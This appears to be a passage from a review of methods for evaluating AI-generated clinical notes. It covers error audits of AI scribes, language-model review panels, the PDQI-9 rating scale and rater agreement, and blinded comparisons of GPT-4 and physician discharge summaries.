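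Resident physicians rated the clinical summary as accurate in seven of the nine test cases and complete in eight, and the plan as accurate in seven and complete in seven. On the main question, whether they would sign the document, they answered "yes" for three, "yes, with minor changes" for five and "no" for one. The team also reports favorable results on potential harm. With nine cases, however, the data are consistent with a true refusal rate from 2% to 43% and a true accuracy rate from about 45% to 94%.

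During development, refusals had fallen from 47% to 18% between two versions of the prompt, but the team had added the option "yes, with minor changes" at the same time. The share of plain "yes" answers rose only from 53% to 54%. Better summaries may explain some of the fall in refusals, but the new option may also have contributed.

### A census of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues set out to measure how much of an error rate comes from the reviewers. Their August 2026 census, *One note in three*, covered three unnamed commercial AI scribes. They work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, but they used none of its commercial products to produce the results.

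All three scribes processed the same 142 consultations: the 57 PriMock57 visits, 45 simulated US visits from another public collection, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. One scribe worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, while the other two worked from audio and produced one each. Three notes were missing, all from one consultation, so the total was 565.

Language models then did nearly all of the reviewing:

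1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. In 11 of the searches it looked for one particular kind of error, and in the last for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them as having high or medium importance.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed those 5,898 against the full note and transcript. The instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so.
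3. GPT-5.4 decided the cases on which they disagreed.

The panel confirmed 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Different searches often turned up the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A model graded 77% of the findings as critical, meaning the error could plausibly affect care or safety.

Errors about allergies and medication made up the largest group. One note recorded a dose of two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to four times a day as one tablet. In another consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, so a later doctor might have withheld aspirin when the patient needed it. Two scribes also described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

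Invented names and sexes formed the second-largest group of errors. One patient, whose name was inaudible, became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to the patient's record might avoid this kind of error, but the three products had no access to one. Excluding the findings about invented identities and dates lowers the share of flawed notes from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The overall error rate also depended on the mix of consultations. The panel confirmed an error in 43.4% of notes on PriMock57 visits and in 28.3% of notes on the US visits.

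### The same candidates under two instructions

To isolate the effect of the review instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review again the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. They kept the model, its settings and the evidence the same. The new instruction was to confirm a candidate error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

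| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the candidate | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A study of the same notes could therefore report errors in about a quarter of them or in nearly all of them. The lenient review kept every error the panel had confirmed and added 889 more. The rate also depended on the model, with GPT-5.5 flagging twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

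The instruction also changed which errors counted. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates confirmed rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is easier to defend when the question is whether the note is wrong than when it is whether someone should move the sentence. The instruction affected comparisons between products as well. The share of candidates confirmed was four and a half times as high for one scribe as for another under the strict instruction, but the gap fell to 1.2 times under the lenient one, and two of the scribes swapped places in the ranking.

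Clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing what it had decided. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 errors the panel had confirmed, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also reviewed candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors.

This supports the confirmed findings, but it also suggests that the clinicians' own standard was closer to the lenient one. The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may instead have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out.

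Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true rate, because no outside authority decides which imperfections count. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 rated as unimportant, and the census couldn't count errors that the model never proposed. The team ran the panel only once, so the effect of chance on its verdicts is unknown. The team also had no clinicians' notes on the same consultations, so the results don't show whether the scribes make more errors than doctors do.

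### Why some audits find mostly omissions

Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors that Kernberg and colleagues counted, but only 23.1% of the findings in the census. The panel's standard explains much of the difference. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications and 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Deciding whether a note should have included something takes more judgment than checking whether a statement appears in a transcript, and under its strict instruction the panel resolved doubts in the note's favor.

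The panel also counted a fact as included if it appeared anywhere in the note. A model re-examined 40 alleged omissions that the panel had rejected and attributed ten of the rejections to this rule. A stricter auditor could call an allergy missing if it appeared only in the Plan, since a doctor who checks the allergy list would miss it.

The mix of errors also differs between products. Fox and colleagues describe an audit by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which medical residents read scripted visits aloud to two commercial scribes and flagged errors in the resulting notes. Two reviewers sorted the errors by type. Omissions made up 83% of the 66 errors in one product's notes and 54% of the 61 in the other's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% and 25%, respectively. The same people applied the same rules to both products, so different review standards can't explain the gap.

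Error rates can be closer when studies use the same unit. The census panel confirmed an omission in 15.4% of notes, and in a separate pilot, physicians who rated their own AI-drafted notes reported an omission in 18% of them. The similarity could still be a coincidence, because the two groups of reviewers had little else in common.

### Is a reasonable inference an error?

Suppose a patient has had burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. An auditor has to decide whether a note that says "peptic ulcer disease" contains an error.

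In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that a medical note is an interpretation of the visit, and that clinicians routinely record diagnoses they did not say aloud. They warn that if evaluators penalize every inference, developers may train models to leave out reasoning that the next doctor needs. The team works for Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor.

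In a test on notes that a language model had written from 100 transcripts, the measured hallucination rate depended on the definition of a hallucination. A language-model judge that counted any claim not explicitly stated in the transcript gave a mean rate of 35.2%. A second judge, which accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and medically reasonable inferences, gave a rate of 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

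Allowing the judge to infer does not explain all of the nearly fourfold drop. The first judge made mistakes that few clinicians would defend. It flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. It also failed to connect a penicillin allergy in the Subjective part with a treatment choice in the Plan. Vachhani and colleagues gave the second judge a medical knowledge base, told it to search all four parts of the note, and allowed it to infer. Because they made these changes together, their results can't show how much each contributed. A similar average also doesn't prove that the judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

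The paper's sample note, about the patient with stomach pain, also shows why strictness is useful. It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the transcript. It also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and doctors use pack-years to judge the risk of lung disease, so the invented amount could matter. The paper's table of example claims lists neither detail. It lists two obvious fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the sample note.

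Other additions in the note fall under the paper's definition of acceptable inference, but they still cause problems:

- The Assessment says "Peptic ulcer disease" without "probable" or "suspected". A later reader would assume that the doctor had made the diagnosis, when the doctor was still ordering tests.
- The Objective part says "Alert, in no acute distress". The paper justifies this as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The phrase reports an observation that nobody voiced.
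- The Plan suggests considering a referral to a specialist if symptoms persist. This is reasonable advice, but the doctor didn't give it.

The follow-up advice in the San Francisco summaries raises the same issue. Telling a patient when to return to the emergency department may be good medicine, but if a summary records advice that nobody gave, the next clinician may not think to give it, and the hospital has a false record of what the patient was told.

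Regulators may care about the distinction too. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's medical device rules do not cover a scribe that only transcribes conversations, but they do cover one that generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state. A vendor there could lower its reported hallucination rate by counting inferences as supported, but doing so would also provide evidence that its product needs regulation.

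Strict and lenient error counts partly measure different things. A strict count, which treats inferences as errors, estimates how much a clinician must verify before signing, because the transcript doesn't confirm an inferred diagnosis. A count that accepts inferences estimates how much of the note is medically unreasonable. Auditors could report inferences as a separate category so that readers can calculate either figure.

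### What a published error rate needs to state

Hospitals already have to ask for these numbers. NHS England requires organizations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for producing one. A reader needs at least four details to interpret such a rate:

- The unit, such as sentences, expected facts or whole notes. "1.47%" and "about a third" can describe the same set of notes.
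- The source from which the model wrote the note, and whether it was complete. Redacted records, inaudible recordings and missing patient details all invite a model to guess.
- The severity threshold. One vendor published a capture rate of 90.2% that counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.
- The review instruction, including who or what did the reviewing, whether a fact in the wrong section counts as present, and whether inferences count as supported.

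Khoruzhaya and colleagues drew up a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. In it, they ask researchers to publish their prompts, including those for any language-model judge, and to describe how they detected hallucinations. In their review of 216 publications, 98% did not refer to any reporting standard.

In the census, 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one error of medium or high importance that language models could find no defensible reason to reject. Three AI scribes wrote the notes from recorded or scripted consultations, without access to patient records, so the figure may not apply to hospitals whose scribes can read those records.

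## Clinicians' rating scales and how far raters agree

Counting the errors in a note doesn't show whether a doctor would find it clear or useful, so researchers usually ask clinicians to read notes and rate their qualities. The most widely used scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, which dates from 2012, when people wrote the notes. Two clinicians who use it to rate the same note can give very different scores.

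### The PDQI-9

The rater scores nine items from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45.

| Item | What an ideal note does |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Contains the latest test results and recommendations |
| Accurate | Contains no incorrect information |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient |
| Useful | Gives highly relevant information or analysis |
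| Organized | Has a structure that helps the reader follow the patient's course |
| Comprehensible | Is clear throughout |
| Succinct | Is brief and avoids repetition |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and a plan for care |
| Internally consistent | Has no parts that contradict or ignore each other |

The items "accurate" and "thorough" assess much the same qualities that auditors measure as faithfulness and completeness. Most of the other items concern the writing and the reasoning.

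Stetson and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, tested the scale on three admission notes, three progress notes and three discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of doctors' training programs and 24 other senior physicians and chief residents rated the notes with the PDQI-9 and also gave each note a single overall grade. The notes with the best overall grades scored significantly higher on the PDQI-9 than those with the worst, and agreement between raters was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect). Stetson and colleagues called for further trials at other hospitals and in more specialties.

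Kernberg and colleagues judged ChatGPT-4's mean score of 29.7 against benchmarks from this study, which were 26.2 for bad notes and 36.6 for good ones. The study had only nine notes, so each benchmark can rest on no more than a few hospital documents. Across the scale's nine items, the bad notes averaged 2.9 per item, which is almost the middle of the range. Raters evidently gave even these notes a fair number of 3s and 4s.

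The benchmarks don't transfer well to other settings. Notes on diabetes visits in primary care have averaged 28.9 when doctors wrote them and 30.3 when human scribes did. In *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, a trial of dictation in hospital, notes from both groups of physicians averaged about 35. Notes from an Australian emergency department averaged 37.8. ChatGPT-4's 29.7 looks poor compared with the 2012 benchmarks but ordinary compared with the diabetes notes. The doctors who wrote the diabetes notes may have done a worse job than the others, or the raters may have been stricter, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

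### Versions with seven to eleven items

Many researchers change the scale to suit their study. They often drop "up-to-date", because a simulated patient has no earlier records and raters of real notes may not see the rest of the chart. *Validating the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument for Intensive Care Unit–Ward Transfer Notes* (Lyons, Rojas and colleagues, 2024) also dropped "accurate", because its raters had no chart to check the notes against. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of US veterans' clinics, kept "accurate" but dropped "useful", because the researchers found its definition ambiguous. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* reworded "synthesized" so that clinicians rated whether the note reflected their own understanding of the patient.

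Studies of AI scribes often add items to the original nine-item scale. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a ten-item version that omits "up-to-date" and adds "free from hallucination" and "free from bias".

The same total means something different on each version:

| Version | Change from the original | Range | Position of a score of 30 within the range |
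|---|---|---|---|
| 7 items, Lyons and colleagues | Without "up-to-date" and "accurate" | 7 to 35 | 82% |
| 7 items, veterans' clinics | Without "up-to-date" and "useful" | 7 to 35 | 82% |
| 8 items, rehabilitation | Without "up-to-date"; "synthesized" reworded | 8 to 40 | 69% |
| 9 items | None | 9 to 45 | 58% |
| 10 items, Foo and colleagues | Without "up-to-date"; hallucination and bias added | 10 to 50 | 50% |
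| 11 items | Hallucination and bias added | 11 to 55 | 43% |

Subtracting the lowest possible total from a score and dividing by the range of possible totals makes scores from versions of different lengths comparable. ChatGPT-4's score becomes (29.7 − 9) / 36, or about 58%. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* describes a Veterans Health Administration study that used a ten-item version. In one of its cases, a visit for low back pain, notes by people averaged 43.8, or about 85%, and notes by AI scribes averaged 20.3, or about 26%.

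These scores still don't show that ChatGPT-4 wrote better notes than those scribes, because the cases and the raters were different. Rescaling also can't correct for a change of items. Suppose a note gets a 3 on all nine original items, which puts it at 50% of the range. The ten-item version replaces one of those items with two new ones, and the same note might get a 5 on both if it contains no invented facts and nothing prejudiced. Its total would then be 34, or 60% of the range.

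### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance, as a share of the most they could. Suppose two clinicians each check the same 100 notes for errors:

| | Clinician B finds an error | Clinician B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A finds an error | 10 | 10 |
| Clinician A finds none | 10 | 70 |

In an example where two clinicians review the same 100 notes, each flags 20 and they agree on 80. If each had picked 20 notes at random, they would be expected to agree on 68% of the notes, with both flagging 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both passing 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.38. That is close to the median of 0.36 among the Flemish clinicians who reviewed GPT-4o's summaries of discharge letters.

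Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For scores such as PDQI-9 totals, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the notes rather than from differences between raters or chance. Many papers report the ICC for a panel's average score. The formula applied earlier to the Flemish panel can be reversed to find a single rater's reliability, which is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*) when the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *R*.

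The average of many raters' scores can be much more reliable than one rater's score. Lyons and colleagues had 24 physicians rate 12 notes that residents had written for patients leaving intensive care. They called the ICC of 0.89 strong, but it describes the average of all 24 physicians. The reliability of one physician's score, calculated from that ICC, was about 0.25. The individual ratings fit that lower figure better, since two of the notes each received scores from 8 to 33 on a scale from 7 to 35.

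### Two raters, one note

The weakest result for the PDQI-9 comes from the emergency department at Cabrini, a private hospital in Melbourne. In a 2017 study, researchers there randomly selected 220 notes, half written with a human scribe and half by doctors alone. An emergency physician and a senior nurse or resident independently scored nearly all of them. The correlation between the two scores (Pearson's r, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none) was 0.07. One note got 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. All nine raters then scored four notes that the team had chosen as good and poor examples, and the scores didn't distinguish the good notes from the poor ones.

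However, each rater's scores were consistent across the nine items. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items rise and fall together, was 0.93. A likely reason is that each rater formed a general impression of the note and scored every item to match. If so, the nine scores are closer to a single opinion than to nine separate measurements, and a high alpha is no evidence that other raters would share that opinion.

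The conditions were also harder than in 2012. The Cabrini raters had no training in the scale and spent two to four minutes on each note, compared with seven to ten in the original work. They could see only the note from a single consultation. One rater, who had no way to check the notes' accuracy, gave them all a 4 on that item. The researchers thought training might help, but advised against using the PDQI-9 for emergency notes as things stood.

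Raters also answered two yes-or-no questions, and their answers show why kappa is needed. They agreed on 88% of notes when asked whether they could manage the patient from the note alone. But more than nine in ten answers were "yes", so chance would produce about 86% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.1. They agreed on 55% of notes when asked whether the note had errors or omissions, compared with about 51% expected by chance.

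Unreliable scores also make it hard to interpret a finding of no difference. The scribed notes averaged 38.2 and the others 37.4. But if scores depend mostly on who is rating, two sets of notes can get similar averages even when one is better. The Cabrini team called its comparison uninterpretable for this reason.

Foo and colleagues had three experienced general practitioners watch a video of each simulated consultation before scoring the notes. Their agreement varied widely between items. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying the formula for a single rater to the published figures.

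| Item | ICC, average of three raters | Estimated ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Accurate | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Succinct | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Free from hallucination | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Comprehensible | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Free from bias | Below 0.001 | About 0 |
| Total score | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The raters agreed most on qualities they could check against the video. They agreed much less on the two items added for AI, "free from hallucination" and "free from bias", which the team acknowledges nobody had formally validated. The wording may partly explain this. The first item requires everything in the note to be verifiable from the transcript, and the description of the second repeats almost the same condition. Read literally, the rule also counts sensible inferences as hallucinations. For example, one doctor said only "let's get some blood tests done" and then named a liver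 function test in the note, which the raters treated as a hallucination.

Raters also differed in strictness. The notes came from five sources, and one rater's average score for each source ranged from 27 to 44 out of 50, while another's ranged from 46 to 49. Foo and colleagues suspect that raters preferred notes similar to their own. For instance, raters who usually saw patients with both physical and mental health problems liked longer notes.

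Some studies report much better agreement, but they may be using a less strict statistic. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, two clinicians from the relevant specialty rated each note on criteria based largely on the PDQI-9. Their agreement was above 0.7 on the r<sub>WG</sub> index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones. In its basic form, the index is 0.75 when two raters give a note 4 and 5 on a five-point item. If both raters give nearly every note a 4 or a 5, the index will be high even when they completely disagree about which notes are better.

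### Why experts disagree

Savkov and colleagues proposed their consultation checklists because clinicians working from recordings had disagreed so much about the errors in computer-generated notes. They suspected that the disagreement came more from the task than from the training. Clinicians have no standard way to match what they hear in a consultation with what they read in a note, and they differ over which of a patient's statements belong in the note.

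They think a rating scale with few items can't show what is wrong with a text, but that adding items makes rating harder and more subjective. They cite an evaluation whose raters found its 30-item scale too difficult to use.

Agreement was better with the checklists, but the figure of 0.97 measures agreement only on the number of items each rater found missing. Agreement on individual items was lower, because two raters can report the same number of missing facts but mean different ones. Unlike the Cabrini raters, these raters had also completed two practice notes and met to settle their disagreements before they started.

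Another remedy is to average scores from more raters. If one rater's reliability is about 0.3, as for the total score in Foo's study, it takes about ten raters per note to reach 0.8. Few hospitals could afford that for routine checks. Comparing two products is easier because each rater can score many notes from both, so a strict rater lowers both averages.

### A scale for summaries written by language models

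The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is a 2025 adaptation of the PDQI-9 for summaries that language models write from patient records. It keeps seven of the original items: accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized. It replaces "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with items on whether the summary cites the notes behind its statements and whether it uses stigmatizing language about the patient.

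The scale's developers settled its content through rounds of expert review. They then tested it on summaries that GPT-4o and two open models, Mixtral 8x7b and Llama 3-8b, had written from real records in several specialties. Each summary drew on multiple documents, so the task was closer to writing a discharge summary than to turning one conversation into a note. The developers also checked whether the scale could distinguish high-quality summaries from poor ones.

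Agreement among the five evaluators was higher by ICC than by Krippendorff's alpha: 0.79 versus 0.42 for "thorough", 0.75 versus 0.35 for "useful", and 0.61 versus 0.31 for "synthesized". As with the Flemish panel, averaging probably explains most of the gap. If single raters agree at 0.42, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.78 for the average of five, close to the published ICC. A hospital that plans to have one doctor score each summary should therefore expect agreement nearer the lower figures. Researchers have also had language models apply the scale, as in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*.

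Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) also found gaps in reliability beyond medical notes. Their review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, covered 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models.

### A wrong dose in a tidy note

Suki, which sells an AI scribe, published the most direct criticism of the PDQI-9. In *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, Swanson and Gupta (2026) argue that the scale suits the faults of human notes better than those of language models. A model can put an incorrect dose into a well-organized, consistent note, and the total score then doesn't reveal the error.

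Adding up item scores can rank a note with a dangerous error above a note with none. Suppose a note would earn 5 on all nine items, but the rater spots a wrong dose and cuts "accurate" to 1. The note still totals 41 out of 45, while a plainer note with no errors that earns 4 on every item totals 36. If the rater misses the error, the gap grows from five points to nine.

Suki also tested the scale on 84 paired notes from internal medicine, oncology, pediatrics and orthopedic surgery, written by two models it was considering for its own product. According to Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026), two reviewers of the same note agreed no more often than a coin flip would predict, and on made-up or incorrect facts "they didn't agree at all". Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a hallucination, their accuracy ratings were unreliable, and their consistency depended on which model had written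 the note.

Suki has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook* reports that the company works with more than 400 health systems and is exploring its own evaluation rubric. *The broken ruler* ends with an invitation to see Suki's product. It also gives no agreement coefficient. "A coin flip" is hard to interpret for a five-point item because chance agreement depends on how often raters use each score.

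The results from Cabrini and from Foo's study, which have no connection to Suki, support the general complaint, especially about hallucinations, but less so about accuracy. Foo's three raters reached a panel ICC of 0.75 on accuracy after watching the consultations, so part of the problem may be what raters get to see. Evaluators could also keep the scale but deal with wrong doses by reporting the "accurate" item separately or failing any note with a serious error, whatever its total score.

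Suki instead prefers to check each sentence for specific types of error and to publish how well reviewers agree. Its chief medical officer, Kevin Wang, gave Fierce Healthcare an example of an error this might catch. A note could say that a patient has latent tuberculosis, in which the infection is present but inactive, when treatment has already cured the patient's tuberculosis. The two descriptions differ by a few words, but the patient might need different medication.

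### What an error list leaves out

A note can contain every correct fact and still be hard to use. If a chatbot returned all 60 items on a checklist in the order the patient mentioned them, the note would have perfect recall and precision, but the next doctor would have to work out which symptom came first and why the first treatment was stopped. *Beyond Time Saved* argues for judging more than discrete facts, because clinicians also need the timing of symptoms, the patient's own explanation of the illness and a coherent story. Doctors have complained that rigid templates get in the way of telling that story. The paper recommends the PDQI-9 as a starting point for outpatient consultation notes but considers it less suitable for emergency care.

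A PDQI-9 total also measures usability only indirectly. Lyons and colleagues asked their raters whether they could manage the patient from the note alone if someone called for help. The answers correlated only moderately with the total score, at 0.48. Two of the notes had almost identical averages, 25.0 and 25.2 out of 35, yet 58% of the physicians would have relied on one and 92% on the other. Raters' scores for succinctness were not significantly related to their answers, so a note that rates well for succinctness may still lack information needed to manage the patient.

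Asking clinicians whether they could use the note avoids that gap, though the Cabrini raters agreed barely more than chance would predict when they answered a similar question. Some teams combine methods. Researchers in the veterans' clinics rated each note's quality on seven PDQI-9 items and also checked whether it contained 18 other elements, such as the reason for the visit and a medication list.

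## Blinded comparisons with notes written by clinicians

Researchers compare a language model's note with a clinician's note on the same patient, because an error count or a score out of 45 doesn't show whether a clinician would have written a better one. Raters score both notes in random order without knowing where either came from, and in many studies they also say which they prefer. Because the same raters score both notes, a strict rater or a difficult case affects both scores.

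Raters can sometimes tell whether a clinician or a model wrote a note, even when the author's name is removed. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries at a Dutch hospital. The physicians' summaries averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966, while the model's averaged 124 and never exceeded 176. Each rater read about 73 pairs, enough to notice a pattern. In an earlier study by the same group, clinicians correctly identified most of the generated summaries.

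Style can also reveal a note's author. In pilot tests for *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), the model was inconsistent in using standard abbreviations such as "SOB" for shortness of breath. The team added an abbreviation guide to the prompt, partly so that raters wouldn't recognize the model's work. As a different precaution, Foo and colleagues didn't tell their raters that a person had written any of the notes.

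The conditions under which the clinician wrote the note matter as much as the blinding. Some studies reuse a note that a doctor wrote during the patient's care. That doctor was probably in a hurry, but had also met the patient and may have known things that appear nowhere else in the record. Raters who check the note against the record can mistake these details for fabrications. Other studies have a clinician write a note from the same recording or file that the model received. This is a fairer test of writing, but the clinician has no patient waiting, so the note may be better than those in ordinary practice.

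### Early studies of GPT-4

In *ChatGPT-4 generates orthopedic discharge documents faster than humans maintaining comparable quality* (2024), Rosenberg, Magnéli and colleagues invented six orthopedic cases, three in Sweden and three in Switzerland. Two physicians each wrote a discharge summary and a letter to the patient for three of the cases, then used ChatGPT-4 to produce the same documents. Fifteen orthopedic surgeons and residents judged the documents.

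The panel considered ChatGPT-4's documents suitable for clinical use without corrections in 38 of 61 evaluations (62%), compared with 32 of 59 (54%) for the physicians' documents. It flagged four hallucinations in ChatGPT-4's documents and six in the physicians'. The discharge summaries averaged 80.7 out of 100 for ChatGPT-4 and 74.3 for the physicians. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 8.9 points in the physicians' favor to 21.9 in ChatGPT-4's, so either could have a sizable advantage.

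This comparison also had only two physician writers, at least one of whom was not writing in a native language. ChatGPT-4 did slightly better on the Swedish cases and the physicians on the Swiss ones, which may reflect differences between the two writers. The team left out discharge medication, the section with the most hallucinations in the later Flemish study, because prescribing practices vary between hospitals.

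*ChatGPT's Ability to Assist with Clinical Documentation* (Baker, Dwyer and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of documenting a patient's history, rather than comparing a model with a person. Eleven medical students, residents and attending surgeons interviewed actors playing patients. Each participant typed one history of the present illness, dictated another and used ChatGPT for a third, in an order randomized by group. The ChatGPT histories were longer and scored higher on the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, but 36% of them contained incorrect information.

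Each participant had one ChatGPT history, so 36% is four histories out of 11, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The reviewers also agreed poorly on quality. Critics of the scale would expect high scores alongside frequent errors.

*Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) reported a clearer advantage for GPT-4. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with those of human experts on three tasks: summarizing radiology reports, condensing patients' written questions, and writing problem lists from progress notes. They preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the human one in 19%, and rated the two as equivalent in 45%. For radiology reports, no physician rated the human summary as more correct in any of the 100 samples.

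Both the experts and GPT-4 made things up. One expert's problem list included a urinary tract infection that the patient didn't have, and a reader commented that the human "is hallucinating". In another list, GPT-4 invented several conditions, including eosinophilia, a raised count of one type of white blood cell. Van Veen and colleagues took positive correlations as evidence that the readers' scores were reliable, but a positive correlation can be weak.

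GPT-4's prompt included worked examples and, for two of the tasks, a specified length, such as 15 words or fewer for summarizing a patient's question. The physicians did not judge summaries of doctor-patient conversations, which the team assessed only with automatic scores. The result therefore applies to short summaries of existing text, not to visit notes.

### Discharge summaries from real hospital stays

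In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) compared summaries of 100 randomly selected hospital stays in San Francisco, each lasting three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from the notes for that stay. The physician's version came from the patient's record.

Two hospital doctors independently checked both versions of each summary against the notes from the stay, and a third person merged the duplicate errors. Those two doctors and two others, who worked in primary care or nursing facilities, then scored each version's overall quality. The 2025 version in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and the preprint give these averages:

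| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
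| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Overall quality did not differ significantly, and the study was large enough that a big difference is unlikely. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.25 points lower and 0.05 points higher than the physicians. The reviewers' preferences didn't differ significantly either.

GPT-4 Turbo made about 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions accounted for roughly four-fifths of the difference. The reviewers rated its summaries as more harmful overall, probably because they contained more errors, since its errors were no more harmful on average. Both harm scores were below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience. Six of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse, and ten of those eleven were omissions.

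Williams and colleagues point out that some of the physicians' hallucinations may not be mistakes, because a physician writing the summary might have had new information that wasn't in the earlier notes. They also suspect that some reviewers could guess which summaries physicians had written, because these used more abbreviations and contained more marks where software had removed names and other identifying details. Classifying errors was hard even for experienced doctors, and after a training exercise eight reviewers met the team's criteria for retraining.

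Mehri and colleagues ran their comparison at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. They included 292 patients from 16 departments, all discharged in one week of April 2025. A tool built into the Epic record system used GPT-4o to write the summaries, and nobody edited them. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, median (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 5.00 |
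| Correctness, median (1 to 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Conciseness, median (1 to 5) | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Total, median (3 to 15) | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| Both raters would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| One rater would trust it | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Neither rater would trust it | 3.1% | 0% |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of summary were of comparable quality, largely because their total scores were equal. But the total gives completeness and conciseness equal weight, and GPT-4o scored half a point lower on the first and half a point higher on the second. On the trust question, which involved no such trade-off, at least one rater distrusted 43 of GPT-4o's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians'.

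Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, the main thing a summary of a hospital stay should contain, and nine lacked the management plan. The team excluded six patients for whom the tool failed to produce a usable summary. Counting those failures would lower the share of summaries that both raters trusted from 85.3% to 83.6%.

The correctness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the raters didn't have the patients' records. They could notice that the two versions disagreed, but often couldn't tell which was right. They reported no hallucinations, but could have missed some for the same reason. Completeness is also hard to judge without the record, since the longer version will tend to look more complete.

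Agreement between raters on the total score, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.87 for GPT-4o's summaries and 0.85 for the physicians'. AC2 corrects for chance in a way that keeps it high when most scores fall at one end of the scale, which suits these data because at least half of the correctness scores were at the maximum. But like the r<sub>WG</sub> index, it can be high even when raters disagree about which summaries are better.

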